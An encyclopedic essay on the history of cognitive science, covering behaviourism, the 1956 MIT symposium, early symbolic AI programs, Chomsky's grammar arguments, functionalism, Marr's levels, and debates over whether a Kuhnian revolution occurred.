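# The convergence and fragmentation of cognitive science

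## How four disciplines came to study the mind together

Cognitive science is the joint study of mind and intelligence by psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. It took shape in the United States in the 1950s, when researchers in several of these fields began to explain thinking as information processing. By the end of the 1970s, it had a name, a journal and a society. Psychology, linguistics, computer science and philosophy supplied most of the early ideas. Cognitive scientists disagree about whether these disciplines ever became one science.

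### What the behaviourists ruled out

For much of the first half of the twentieth century, American experimental psychologists could not respectably talk about the mind. Behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable behaviour and its causes in the environment, began as a complaint about method. Many psychologists of the 1900s relied on introspection, in which trained observers reported their own sensations. If a rival could not reproduce a psychologist's findings, the psychologist could blame the rival's observers. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, pointed out that chemists in the same position blame the apparatus or impure chemicals. He wanted psychologists to give up the words "consciousness", "mind", "mental states" and "imagery" for good, and to predict responses from stimuli and stimuli from responses, in both people and animals.

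B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of the mid-century, raised a further objection in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950). If a psychologist explains a hungry animal's behaviour by saying that it expects food, the psychologist then has to explain the expecting, which is at least as hard as explaining the behaviour. Because the word feels like an answer, the search tends to stop there. Skinner thought the same of appeals to the nervous system. He proposed counting responses instead. A pigeon's rate of pecking at a disc rises as it learns and falls when the food stops coming, and a psychologist can study that curve without positing anything inside the bird.

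This argument is better than its later reputation suggests. Citing an inner state explains nothing until somebody can say what the state is and how it produces the behaviour, and in 1950 hardly anyone could.

George Miller, who went to graduate school at Harvard in the early 1940s, learned to put his ideas into the approved vocabulary. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) recalled that perception became "discrimination", memory became "learning" and language became "verbal behavior". The ban was not absolute, though. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, note that Clark Hull allowed unobservable drives into his laws of learning and that Edward Tolman held that rats had mental maps of their mazes. Social and clinical psychologists never stopped talking about the mind, and abroad Frederic Bartlett in Cambridge, Jean Piaget in Geneva and Alexander Luria in Moscow kept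 studying memory and thought. American linguists mostly followed the behaviourists. The influential Leonard Bloomfield insisted on analysing only speech that a linguist had directly observed.

### Signals, feedback and computers

Engineers and mathematicians, many of them on war work, made inner processes respectable again. During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Although the device was not a success, the work led Wiener, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, to define purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between the present state of affairs and a goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published the idea in 1943, calling the mechanism negative feedback, meaning that signals from the goal hold back any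 action that would overshoot it. Behaviourists distrusted words such as "purpose", which engineers were now using to describe machines.

Wiener named the study of such systems cybernetics. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, helped organise a series of meetings on it between 1945 and 1953 that brought together mathematicians, communication engineers and physiologists. McCulloch admitted that the participants had never been unanimous about anything except tautologies and what one of them had personally observed. Cybernetics did not last as a single movement, but other fields took over parts of it, including the networks of simplified neurons that McCulloch had designed with the logician Walter Pitts.

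Meanwhile Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had worked out how to measure information. He defined the information in a message as the amount by which it reduces uncertainty, whatever the message is about. Choosing among N equally likely messages takes log₂ N bits, so choosing between two takes one bit and choosing among eight takes three. Miller used the measure in his doctoral research to show that listeners understand speech through noise more easily when the messages are redundant, because fewer bits are then needed to determine what the speaker meant. He got stuck soon afterwards because the measure gave him probabilities, which explained little about the psychological processes behind them.

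The digital computer supplied what Shannon's measure lacked, a memory that held instructions as well as data, and its response to an input depended on both. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, wrote that such a machine gave psychologists "operational and unobjectionable" readings of words like "purpose" and "insight". This partly met Skinner's challenge, although they did not mention him. If a program containing goals and stored strategies produces the behaviour, researchers can inspect every step between stimulus and response, and no step relies on an unexplained expectation. The program alone cannot establish that people take the same steps.

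### The symposium of September 1956

On 10 September 1956 a special interest group in information theory opened a three-day symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first day was devoted to coding theory. The second day, by Miller's account, included seven papers, three of which became founding documents of cognitive science.

Allen Newell, of the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, and Herbert Simon, a professor of administration at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, opened the morning with the Logic Theorist, a program for finding proofs in symbolic logic. In *The logic theory machine* (1956), they stressed that it relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search, much like those that psychologists had observed in people. They specified the program there but left running it on a computer for other papers. Its first run had needed no computer. Simon recalled,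 in a passage reproduced in *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that one January evening in 1956 he and Newell handed index cards to his wife, his three children and some graduate students, each of whom then acted as one subroutine or one piece of memory. The episode illustrates that a program describes a process that very different things can carry out.

Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw then ran the program on a computer. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic, and the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter to prove in order. It proved 38 of them, about half of those in under a minute. It worked backwards from the target theorem, looked for known theorems of similar form, and broke the task into subproblems. The team estimated that their main brute-force method would have taken hundreds or even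 thousands of years to find proofs that the program found in minutes.

Newell and colleagues then wiped the earlier proofs from the program's memory and gave it a theorem that it had previously proved in about ten seconds. The program failed, but when they restored one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. People depend similarly on hints and on the order of problems, which Newell and colleagues counted as evidence that the program resembled a human solver. The resemblance was loose, however. They had not fitted the program to data from human subjects, and they expected many of its details to match nothing in human thought.

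Noam Chomsky, a linguist at MIT, argued against Shannon's way of modelling English, in which a device with a fixed number of internal states produces one word each time it moves from state to state. English contains sentences of the form "If S1, then S2" and "Either S3, or S4", and each slot can hold another such sentence. A speaker who begins with "if" must follow it with "then", however much comes in between, so the device has to keep track of every open pair. Chomsky showed in *Three Models for the Description of Language* that a sentence with m such dependencies needs at least 2^m states. Since there is no limit to the nesting in English, no fixed number of states is enough.

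Basing each word on a longer run of preceding words would not help either. Chomsky's example was "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which English speakers read with the normal intonation of a sentence, although probably no two of its words had ever appeared side by side. The same words in reverse order are equally unfamiliar, but speakers hear them as a list. Counts of past word sequences therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two. This argument applies to the simple statistical models of the day; much richer ones came later. Chomsky instead proposed rules that build sentences out of phrases, and further rules, called transformations, that derive complicated sentences from simple ones.

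Miller, who was in the audience, thought this mattered well beyond grammar. The word-by-word models had suited behaviourists because each word could serve as the stimulus for the next. If those models could not produce English, explanations based on chains of stimulus and response were in doubt too.

Miller's own talk at MIT was about how people get round the limits of short-term memory by recoding, or "chunking", information. Earlier that year he had published his paper on "the magical number seven", in which, as Harvard University's *George Armitage Miller* summarises it, very different tasks pointed to the same limit. For instance, people could attach only about seven labels to tones of varying loudness. Chunking helps with a number like 149217761860, whose twelve digits are too many to hold in mind until one notices three familiar dates. Noticing them changes how the person represents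 the stimulus but not the stimulus itself, and a psychologist who may not mention representations has no obvious way to describe the difference.

Miller left the MIT meeting convinced, on grounds he called "more intuitive than rational", that the linguists, programmers and experimental psychologists were each working on part of the same thing, so he later dated the conception of cognitive science to that day, 11 September 1956. Many others have adopted the date, but it rests on one participant's hindsight, and nobody at the time thought the occasion needed a name. Choosing it also favours one strand of the history. Abrahamsen and Bechtel point out that researchers had been linking information theory with the study of the nervous system since the 1940s, and at the same meeting that day Nathaniel Rochester of IBM reported a computer test of Donald Hebb's theory of how groups of brain cells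 come to work together. Miller's list of the day's speakers includes no philosophers or anthropologists.

### What each discipline wanted from the others

Psychologists wanted a language for mental processes that would withstand behaviourist scrutiny. In the summer of 1958, seventeen psychologists and three sociologists attended a three-week institute at RAND to learn to write programs that simulated human subjects. The staff privately thought a semester would have been more realistic. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, about a third of the participants were still working at one o'clock one morning in the final week, and the group agreed by the end that programming languages were a natural way to state psychological theories precisely enough to test. Newell and Simon ran the institute and wrote the report, so its enthusiasm is partly their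 own.

Linguists, in turn, were drawn to psychology. Chomsky held that a theory of language should explain how speakers, from limited experience, can produce and understand sentences they have never encountered and reject ungrammatical ones. Because a catalogue of recorded speech does not explain this human ability, the mind was the obvious place to look for grammar. Miller came to regard grammatical rules as hypotheses about the mental processes behind speech.

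The computer scientists wanted a model of intelligence, and in 1956 human intelligence was the best one available. Newell and his colleagues say they built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, rather than as a theory of human behaviour. But they were convinced that any practicable program for proving theorems would need many of the processes that people use. The same program could therefore serve both engineering and psychology, as long as copying people remained a good way to get results.

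Philosophers had their own problem with dualism, which holds that mental states belong to an immaterial mind and is therefore hard to fit into natural science. Some philosophers had avoided the problem by adopting a behaviourism about meaning, according to which saying that a woman believes she has a dental appointment at two only describes how she tends to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* sets out one difficulty with this view. She will turn up at two only if she also wants to keep the appointment, and "wants" is another mental word, so the translation always needs further mental terms. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers a different objection the most telling. We ordinarily say that Brad behaves jealously because he feels jealous, but if the feeling is just the tendency to behave that way, it cannot also be the cause, since nothing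 causes itself.

Philosophers lacked an account of inner states that were physical and caused behaviour. Newell and his colleagues offered one, perhaps without meaning to. They argued that brains and computers could carry out the same problem-solving process even if neurons did not resemble circuits. This allows a mental state to be a state of a physical system, identified by its function in that system. The idea became the core of the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of rule-governed operations on internal representations. Even so, philosophers mostly stayed at what Abrahamsen and Bechtel call "arm's length" from day-to-day experimental work.

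### Two ways of working together

These motives fitted together well, but that did not amount to a merger of the disciplines. Later arguments about the field depend on the distinction between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work. Work is *multidisciplinary* when several disciplines study one subject and each keeps its own theories and methods. It is *interdisciplinary* when they combine theories and methods into a common framework. *Integration* is the degree to which disciplines share theories, methods, training and collaborators.

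Miller's memoir describes a clear example of multidisciplinary work. In 1978 a committee from several fields met in Kansas City to report on the state of cognitive science for the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which was considering funding more of it. Each member knew their own field and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After some hours the experts were no longer willing to judge one another's fields, so each member summarized their own and three editors patched the summaries together.

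At the 1958 summer institute, Miller and another psychologist, Lyle Jones, wrote a program that put together a grammatical English sentence. They took its procedures from Chomsky's theory of syntax and wrote it in the programming language used for the Logic Theorist. It produced only one sentence, and nobody claimed that it amounted to a new theory of the mind. But the work was interdisciplinary in that the program could not have existed without both linguistics and computing, whereas the Kansas City report would still have made sense without one of its chapters.

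Pairs of disciplines can do plenty of work of this second kind while the field as a whole stays loosely joined. The Kansas City report included a diagram of six disciplines, with lines joining those that already shared an area of research, such as psycholinguistics. It showed eleven of the fifteen possible lines, and by 2003 Miller believed that respectable work existed on all fifteen. Yet in the same memoir he said that he preferred to speak of "the cognitive sciences", in the plural, though he still could not resist the original dream of a unified science. When he left the symposium in 1956, he had foreseen the "progressive elaboration and coordination of their shared concerns", which could describe a federation of disciplines as well as a union.

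## The computational theory of mind that the disciplines shared

Researchers in all four founding disciplines could use the computational theory of mind, whether or not the disciplines had united. According to the theory, mental processes apply rules to representations, which are internal states that stand for something. The rules respond only to the form of a representation, not to what it stands for, so the theory has to explain how they could produce sensible thought.

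### Rules that respond only to form

In 1936, the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless tape divided into cells, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that each step depends only on the symbol under the scanner and the machine's current state. For every such pair, a table gives the next action (write, erase, or move one cell left or right) and the next state. Any two devices that follow the same table count as the same machine, whatever they are made of.

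Such a machine can add. Suppose the tape reads 11+111, with the 1s as tally marks and the scanner at the left end. In state A the scanner moves right until it reaches the plus sign, writes a 1 over it and enters state B. In state B it moves right to the first blank cell, steps back one cell and enters state C. In state C it erases the 1 there and stops, leaving five 1s.

Nothing in the table refers to numbers. The answer is correct because the designer arranged for the marks to change in step with the numbers they stand for. Logicians had already done the same for reasoning. The rule "given P and *if P then Q*, write Q" can be followed by attending only to the shapes of the sentences, and whenever the first two sentences are true, so is the third. *Mind, computational theories of* (Block and Rey, 1998) extends the idea from arithmetic and deduction to induction and decision making. These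 are harder cases, because logicians can prove that a deductive rule never leads from truth to falsehood, and nobody had a comparable proof for inductive rules.

Turing also proved that one machine can imitate any other if the other's table is written on its tape, which is roughly how a programmable computer works. The computational theory doesn't require the mind to be programmable in this way, and nobody thinks that the brain has an endless tape. But the theory's defenders believe that the mind is literally a computing system.

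### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon turned the theory into an empirical claim in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* defines a physical symbol system as containing physical patterns called symbols, which combine into larger structures called expressions. The system also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can then carry out.

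Newell and Simon hypothesised that physical symbol systems have the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligence. They took "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out, when analysed, to be such a system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to show general intelligence. "General" meant the scope of human action, in which behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

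Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which told doctors what kind of cause to look for without naming any particular germ. AI researchers would test whether symbol systems were sufficient for intelligence by building programs for one task after another. Psychologists would test whether such systems were necessary by checking whether symbol systems could explain human thought. As further support, Newell and Simon argued in the lecture that neither behaviourists nor Gestalt psychologists, who stressed organised wholes in perception and thought, had specified a mechanism that could solve complex problems.

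Sufficiency is hard to test because when one program fails at a task, a better-organised one might still succeed. Necessity is even harder to test. Newell and Simon remarked that rival psychological theories were vague enough to be restated in information-processing terms, and they took this as a point in their favour. But if almost any theory can be restated that way, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

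### The Tower of Hanoi in seven moves

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and, in its simplest common version, three discs. The discs start on peg A, with the largest at the bottom, and must end up on peg C. The solver may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order of discs on a peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements. Newell and Simon called such a set of arrangements, and the moves that connect them, a problem space. Solving the puzzle means finding a path through this space from the starting arrangement to the final one.

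*Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) describes means-ends analysis, the method that Newell and Simon thought people use most. The solver finds the biggest difference between the present state and the goal, then looks for a move that would remove it. If something blocks that move, the solver makes removing the obstacle a subgoal and applies the same method to it.

Here the biggest difference is that the large disc is not on C. The medium disc blocks it, so the medium disc has to go to B. The small disc blocks the medium one and must not end up on B, so it goes to C. The solver has now set three goals and can make a move.

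| Move | Disc | From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | A | C | Free the medium disc |
| 2 | Medium | A | B | Free the large disc |
| 3 | Small | C | B | Empty peg C |
| 4 | Large | A | C | Put the large disc in place |
| 5 | Small | B | A | Free the medium disc |
| 6 | Medium | B | C | Put the medium disc in place |
| 7 | Small | A | C | Put the small disc in place |

The puzzle takes at least seven moves. The large disc cannot move until the other two are stacked on B, which takes three moves. Moving the large disc takes one more, and putting the other two back on top of it takes another three. The third move takes a disc off the peg where it will finally belong. Anderson notes that people are reluctant to make moves like this. A solver that only chose moves that made the position look more like the goal would not make it, but one with the subgoal of emptying C would.

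The Logic Theorist had already worked backwards from the theorems to be proved. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon built its successor, the General Problem Solver, around means-ends analysis, and they based many of its mechanisms on what people said when asked to think aloud. Newell and Simon compared transcripts of these sessions, called protocols, with the program's trace (its printed record of goals and moves) and looked for goals that appeared in only one of the two. They could then revise the program and compare again.

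Anderson reproduces a protocol, from a later study of a larger Tower of Hanoi, that illustrates a match between a person's reasoning and a program's. The subject says that disc 4 has to go to peg 3 but disc 3 is in the way, so disc 3 must go to peg 2, but disc 1 is in the way there. So disc 1 goes to peg 3. A means-ends program would build the same stack of goals in the same order.

It is less clear how much such a match proves. According to Anderson, the models could predict nearly every move a person made, but researchers never agreed on how to measure the fit. They often had to write a separate model for each person, and even the same person will solve a problem differently on different days. Timing gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. Anderson and a colleague found that the time people took to make a move in this puzzle correlated strongly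 with the number of subgoals they had to set before it.

People don't necessarily begin with the recursive strategy of starting from the largest disc. Ruiz and Newell describe solvers who start with guided trial and error, never moving the same disc twice in a row and never returning a disc to the peg it has just left, and who adopt the recursive strategy later. A program that has this strategy from the outset describes a skilled solver but doesn't explain how people learn the strategy.

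### What nested sentences require of a speaker

Subgoals nest inside goals, and Chomsky had found the same kind of nesting in grammar. He argued that no device with a fixed number of states can produce all the sentences of English. The argument is easiest to follow in an artificial language whose sentences are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, always some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

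A device with ten states that reads these strings from left to right passes through eleven points between reading no a's and reading ten a's, so it must be in the same state at two of them. If those points come after three a's and after seven, for example, the device cannot treat the two cases differently from then on. If it accepts three a's followed by three b's, it also accepts seven a's followed by three b's, which is not a sentence. A device with any larger finite number of states fails in the same way on longer strings.

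The two rules Z → ab and Z → aZb can do what the device cannot. The arrow means "rewrite as". Starting from Z, the rules can produce aZb, then aaZbb, then aaabbb. The second rule's output contains another Z, so the rule can apply any number of times. Besides "if" and "then", Chomsky's English examples included "The man who said that S is arriving today", in which "man" requires "is" however long the sentence S is.

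Pullum (2011), in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures*, denies that Chomsky ever proved that English is beyond finite-state devices. Chomsky's argument relies on pairing "if" with "then", but "if" often occurs without "then". Finding a nested pattern somewhere inside English is also not enough, because a finite-state device can accept every possible string of a's and b's, including all the nested ones. Pullum also cites a 1957 finding that m dependencies require only m states, far fewer than the 2<sup>m</sup> that Chomsky gave, although both numbers grow without limit. Even if these objections to the proof hold, English may well be beyond finite-state devices.

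Chomsky anticipated a more practical objection, that nobody utters endlessly long sentences. He conceded that a finite-state grammar becomes possible if grammarians limit sentence length, but it would be little better than a list. A list cannot explain how speakers handle new sentences, and Chomsky argued that a chain of habits linking each word to the next cannot explain it either. A speaker's knowledge must include recursive rules, which can apply to their own output. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky described this with a phrase from the nineteenth-century linguist Wilhelm von Humboldt, that language "makes infinite use of finite means".

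Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's tacit knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real time. A linguist's rules could therefore describe what speakers know without being steps they run through each time they speak. In 1962 Miller found that sentences requiring more grammatical transformations were harder to understand and remember, which suggested that competence and performance were closely connected. Abrahamsen and Bechtel report that later studies gave mixed results, and by 1970 even Chomsky's sympathisers thought the connection was more abstract.

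### Why the material does not matter

Philosophers still had to say what kind of thing a mental state is. Hilary Putnam, who brought the computational theory into philosophy in 1967, answered that it is a functional state, one defined by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. This view is called functionalism. The argument for it from multiple realisability, the possibility that very different physical systems could have the same mental state, goes roughly as follows:

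1. If pain is a particular type of brain state, every creature in pain has that type of brain state.
2. A creature built quite differently from us, such as a Martian made of silicon, could be in pain without having it.
3. So pain is not that type of brain state.
4. What we would share with the Martian is a pattern: injury tends to bring the state on, and the state combines with beliefs and desires to produce behaviour.
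5. So pain is whatever state plays that role.

The first two premises entail the third line, but the last step is weaker, since it is an inference to the best account of what the two creatures have in common. The second premise also relies on an imaginary Martian, and Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, notes that critics doubt whether mental states are in fact realised in such varied ways. Still, functionalism had a clear advantage over behaviourism about meaning. Because it defines a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states, it allows the belief that one has a dental appointment to produce behaviour only in combination with a desire to keep it.

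Putnam's first version identified each mental state with a state in the table of a machine like Turing's. In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected that a person can think an unlimited number of thoughts, while a table has a finite number of states. Chomsky had raised the same difficulty earlier. They also pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, and listing the two thoughts as separate states in a table doesn't explain why these abilities go together.

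Fodor's solution, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), was that thoughts have parts. He proposed that the mind combines representations such as JOHN, LOVES and MARY into sentence-like structures. Someone who has these representations and can combine them can think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, and can form indefinitely many other thoughts. Fodor argued that every workable theory of perception, language and decision making already assumed computation over representations, which made the computational theory "the only game in town". His argument was fair in 1975, but it only compared the theory with the alternatives then available.

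### Marr's cash register

If a mind can be described without saying what it is made of, researchers need to know which kind of description they are giving. David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, distinguished three levels of explanation in his book *Vision* (1982) and illustrated them with a cash register.

At the first level, which Marr called computational, one asks what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, rather than, say, multiplies, because addition fits what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the cashier rings up the goods should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel out its purchase. Marr observed that these are rules of addition.

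The second level is the representation of the numbers and the algorithm that operates on them. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the right-hand digits first and carry. Roman numerals would need a different algorithm, and the tally machine described earlier uses a third. The last level is the physical implementation, which might be metal wheels or electronic circuits, and someone could understand every wheel in a register without learning why it adds.

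The Tower of Hanoi can be described at the same three levels. Its rules and goal define the problem, trial and error and means-ends analysis are alternative algorithms for solving it, and either could run on neurons or silicon. Marr wanted work at each level to inform the others. But because many algorithms can solve the same problem, and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm, the levels also gave psychologists a reason to continue their work without waiting for brain science.

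### What the disciplines borrowed and what they left out

Psychologists took from computing the idea that processes move information between stores. In Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's model of memory, for example, information passes from a sensory store to a short-term store and then to a long-term one. AI researchers took problem-solving strategies from human subjects. Linguists could treat a grammar as an abstract machine, and Chomsky's *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959) ranked types of grammar by power, from those equivalent to a Turing machine down to those equivalent to a finite automaton. Philosophers saw working programs as evidence that inner states could be both physical and meaningful.

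The disciplines borrowed general ideas from one another, such as the idea that language involves rules operating on symbols, more reliably than they borrowed particular theories. In 1972 Terry Winograd of MIT completed SHRDLU, a program that followed English commands about a simulated world of toy blocks. Abrahamsen and Bechtel note that Winograd did not find Chomsky's grammar suitable for the program, and that the grammar he chose instead needed extensive adaptation.

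The disciplines did not always agree on the representations, either. When Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people to rotate geometric figures in their heads, the time they took increased linearly with the angle of rotation. Shepard and Cooper inferred that people rotate something like an image through the intermediate positions. Rotating an image is still an operation on a representation, but it doesn't much resemble rewriting a string of symbols.

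Learning was the most serious omission. By the late 1970s, researchers had made little progress in getting symbolic programs to learn from experience, and the programs tended to fail outside the narrow domains they were written for. Anderson judged that Newell and Simon's work on problem solving had basically no connection with the research on learning that had occupied American psychologists, notably the behaviourists, for decades.

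The computational theory of mind largely left out the body. A Turing machine takes in symbols and produces symbols, and the theory barely explained how a person converts light on the retina into symbols or symbols into muscle movements. It also mostly left out culture. Anthropologists took part mainly through one specialised line of work, which included Roy D'Andrade's research on how people classify their kin. Cognitive scientists followed neuroscience but, according to Abrahamsen and Bechtel, made no major attempt in these years to connect their work to it. Connectionists and advocates of embodied cognition later developed rival theories that addressed several of these omissions.

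### Two early objections

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that the omissions were fatal. From the 1960s onwards he argued that everyday competence depends on a practical grasp of situations, which people acquire by living in a body among other people, and that nobody could write this down as facts and rules. A rule applies only in suitable circumstances. A second rule specifying those circumstances would need a third, and so on. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's programs, for instance, interpreted simple stories using a "script" for restaurant visits, in which the diner orders, eats, pays and leaves. The script doesn't cover what to do if the kitchen catches fire, and any list of such exceptions would itself have exceptions.

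Newell and Simon's general reply to philosophical critics was that their hypothesis might be false, but only empirical evidence could show it, and so far programs had handled a steadily widening range of tasks with no limit in sight. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims to know in advance what computers cannot do. It is weaker against Dreyfus's complaint about hand-written rules, because the programs of the 1970s did struggle outside the simplified settings they were written for. Neural networks that learn from data can now do much of what he thought computers could not.

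John Searle, also a philosopher, assumed for the sake of argument that the programs would succeed. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers. He does everything a computer running the program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that following formal rules is not enough for understanding. He aimed the argument at programs like Schank's, but it applies to any claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind.

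The best-known reply is that Searle is only one component, like the scanner in Turing's machine, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. A functionalist can insist that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands only English and one that understands Chinese. That sounds absurd to anyone who doesn't already accept that the right organisation is enough to make a mind, which is what Searle was disputing.

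## Whether the cognitive revolution was a revolution

"Cognitive revolution" is the usual name for American psychology's return to the study of internal mental processes from the 1950s. Psychologists who use the term often have in mind the theory of scientific change that the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn set out in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). If the theory fits, cognitive scientists started out with a framework that had beaten its rival and united at least the psychologists among them, but many historians think it doesn't fit.

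### What Kuhn meant by a revolution

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in two connected senses. In the narrow sense it is an exemplar, a piece of research that scientists take as a model for their own. In the wider sense it is everything a scientific community takes for granted about what exists, which questions are worth asking and what counts as an answer. Newton's *Principia* supplied physicists with both, and the rival school that followed Descartes faded away. Scientists who share a paradigm can focus on solving puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science, because they no longer argue about foundations.

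Kuhn used the term "anomalies" for puzzles that resist every attempt to solve them. If an anomaly seems fundamental, the field enters a crisis, and researchers, often young, propose alternatives to the existing paradigm. A revolution happens when the supporters of an alternative take over the journals, textbooks and grants and begin a new period of normal science. Kuhn also held that the old and new paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that scientists have no neutral standard for comparing them. The two sides use the same words in different senses and disagree about which problems a good theory must solve, so an experiment that impresses one side may look irrelevant to the other.

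Psychology had a revolution of this kind only if most American experimental psychologists had accepted behaviourism as their paradigm and it then failed to solve puzzles that they themselves cared about. Cognitive psychology must also have replaced behaviourism rather than developed alongside it, and the two camps must have lacked common standards for judging each other's work.

### The participants' story

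Howard Gardner's *The Mind's New Science* (1985) and Bernard Baars's *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology* (1986) did most to establish the story of a revolution. Baars interviewed people on both sides for his book. Both books trace the idea to Karl Lashley's 1948 talk at the Hixon Symposium on brain mechanisms and behaviour. Lashley argued that a pianist's fingers move too fast for the feeling of each keystroke to trigger the next, so something in the brain must organise the sequence in advance. Gardner and Baars date the birth of the new psychology to the MIT symposium of 1956. On this account, the cognitive psychologists won over the next two decades, partly because they had new methods and the prospect of working with other disciplines. Gardner described the victory as "winning the allegiance of the most gifted students of the succeeding generation" (quoted in Engelen, Verhaegh and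 colleagues, *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, 2023).

In 2003, Miller called the cognitive revolution a counter-revolution, because the behaviourists had made the first revolution when they redefined psychology as the science of behaviour. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry wrote in 1988 that it appeared to be "a true shift of paradigm".

The best-known attack on behaviorism was Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. Skinner had tried to explain speech with the concepts he used for pigeons. On his account, a stimulus in the speaker's surroundings controls an utterance, and listeners make similar utterances more likely by reinforcing them, for instance by passing the salt when someone asks for it. Chomsky questioned what these terms could mean outside the laboratory. An experimenter can identify the light that controls a pigeon's pecking before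 the pigeon pecks. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that some subtle property of the painting controlled the response. But Chomsky pointed out that the same person might have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or might have mentioned last summer's camping trip. A follower of Skinner can find a stimulus for each remark only after hearing it, so the stimulus can't be used to predict what the person will say.

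Chomsky made the same complaint about reinforcement. If talking to oneself and the thought of readers not yet born can both be reinforcing, then saying that reinforcement maintains a person's speech means little more than that the person wants to speak. So Skinner's claims about language were false if he meant his terms strictly, and otherwise they were ordinary descriptions of the mind restated in laboratory terms. Chomsky added that young children acquire a grammar quickly, without the careful training that Skinner's theory seemed to require.

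Behaviourists took eleven years to publish a full reply to Chomsky. In 1970, Kenneth MacCorquodale objected that Chomsky had attributed other behaviourists' doctrines to Skinner, such as the idea that reinforcement works by reducing a drive like hunger. The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer Chomsky's example of the painting.

It is unclear whether the review brought down behaviourism. In the 1950s, Skinner received 600 citations in the journals analysed in *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* (Braat, Engelen and colleagues, 2020), fewer than Clark Hull (1,538) or Hull's ally Kenneth Spence (1,077). According to Engelen and colleagues, Chomsky became one of the fastest-rising names among cognitive psychologists only in the late 1960s. The review also fits badly with incommensurability, because Chomsky applied behaviourism's own standard when he asked whether Skinner could identify a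 stimulus independently of the response.

### The case against

Leahey (1992), in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology*, compared psychology's history with Kuhn's requirements for a scientific revolution and concluded that it met almost none of them. He first made the argument in the early 1970s, in a graduate class paper for a teacher who kept telling him that a revolution was under way.

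Leahey denied that behaviourism had ever been a paradigm, since a paradigm is supposed to settle the kinds of questions behaviourists argued about. They disagreed about whether psychologists should study consciousness, look to physiology for explanations, or posit anything between stimulus and response. Those who did posit something disagreed about what it was. Hull thought of his inner variables as placeholders for processes in the nervous system, Tolman thought of his as real but unconscious mental states, and others regarded such variables as convenient fictions.

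Leahey could not find the anomalies either. The psychologist David Palermo had proposed some in 1971, beginning with evidence that children learn to discriminate between stimuli differently from animals. But behaviourists had already explained such findings by adding covert responses to their theories, so that a child could, for example, silently say "bigger" and then respond to the word. The people Baars interviewed remembered plenty of good experiments, but Leahey thought the experimenters were already convinced and designed the studies to persuade others.

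Two studies from the 1960s, which Engelen and colleagues say made psychologists doubt behaviourism, are better candidates than Palermo's. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially, reported in 1961 that their raccoons would rub coins together instead of dropping them in a box for food. John Garcia and Robert Koelling found in 1966 that rats readily learned to connect a taste, but not a light and a noise, with later illness. Both results were hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement could attach any response to any stimulus. But they came too late to explain the work of 1956, and they pointed towards instinct and evolution at least as much as towards computation.

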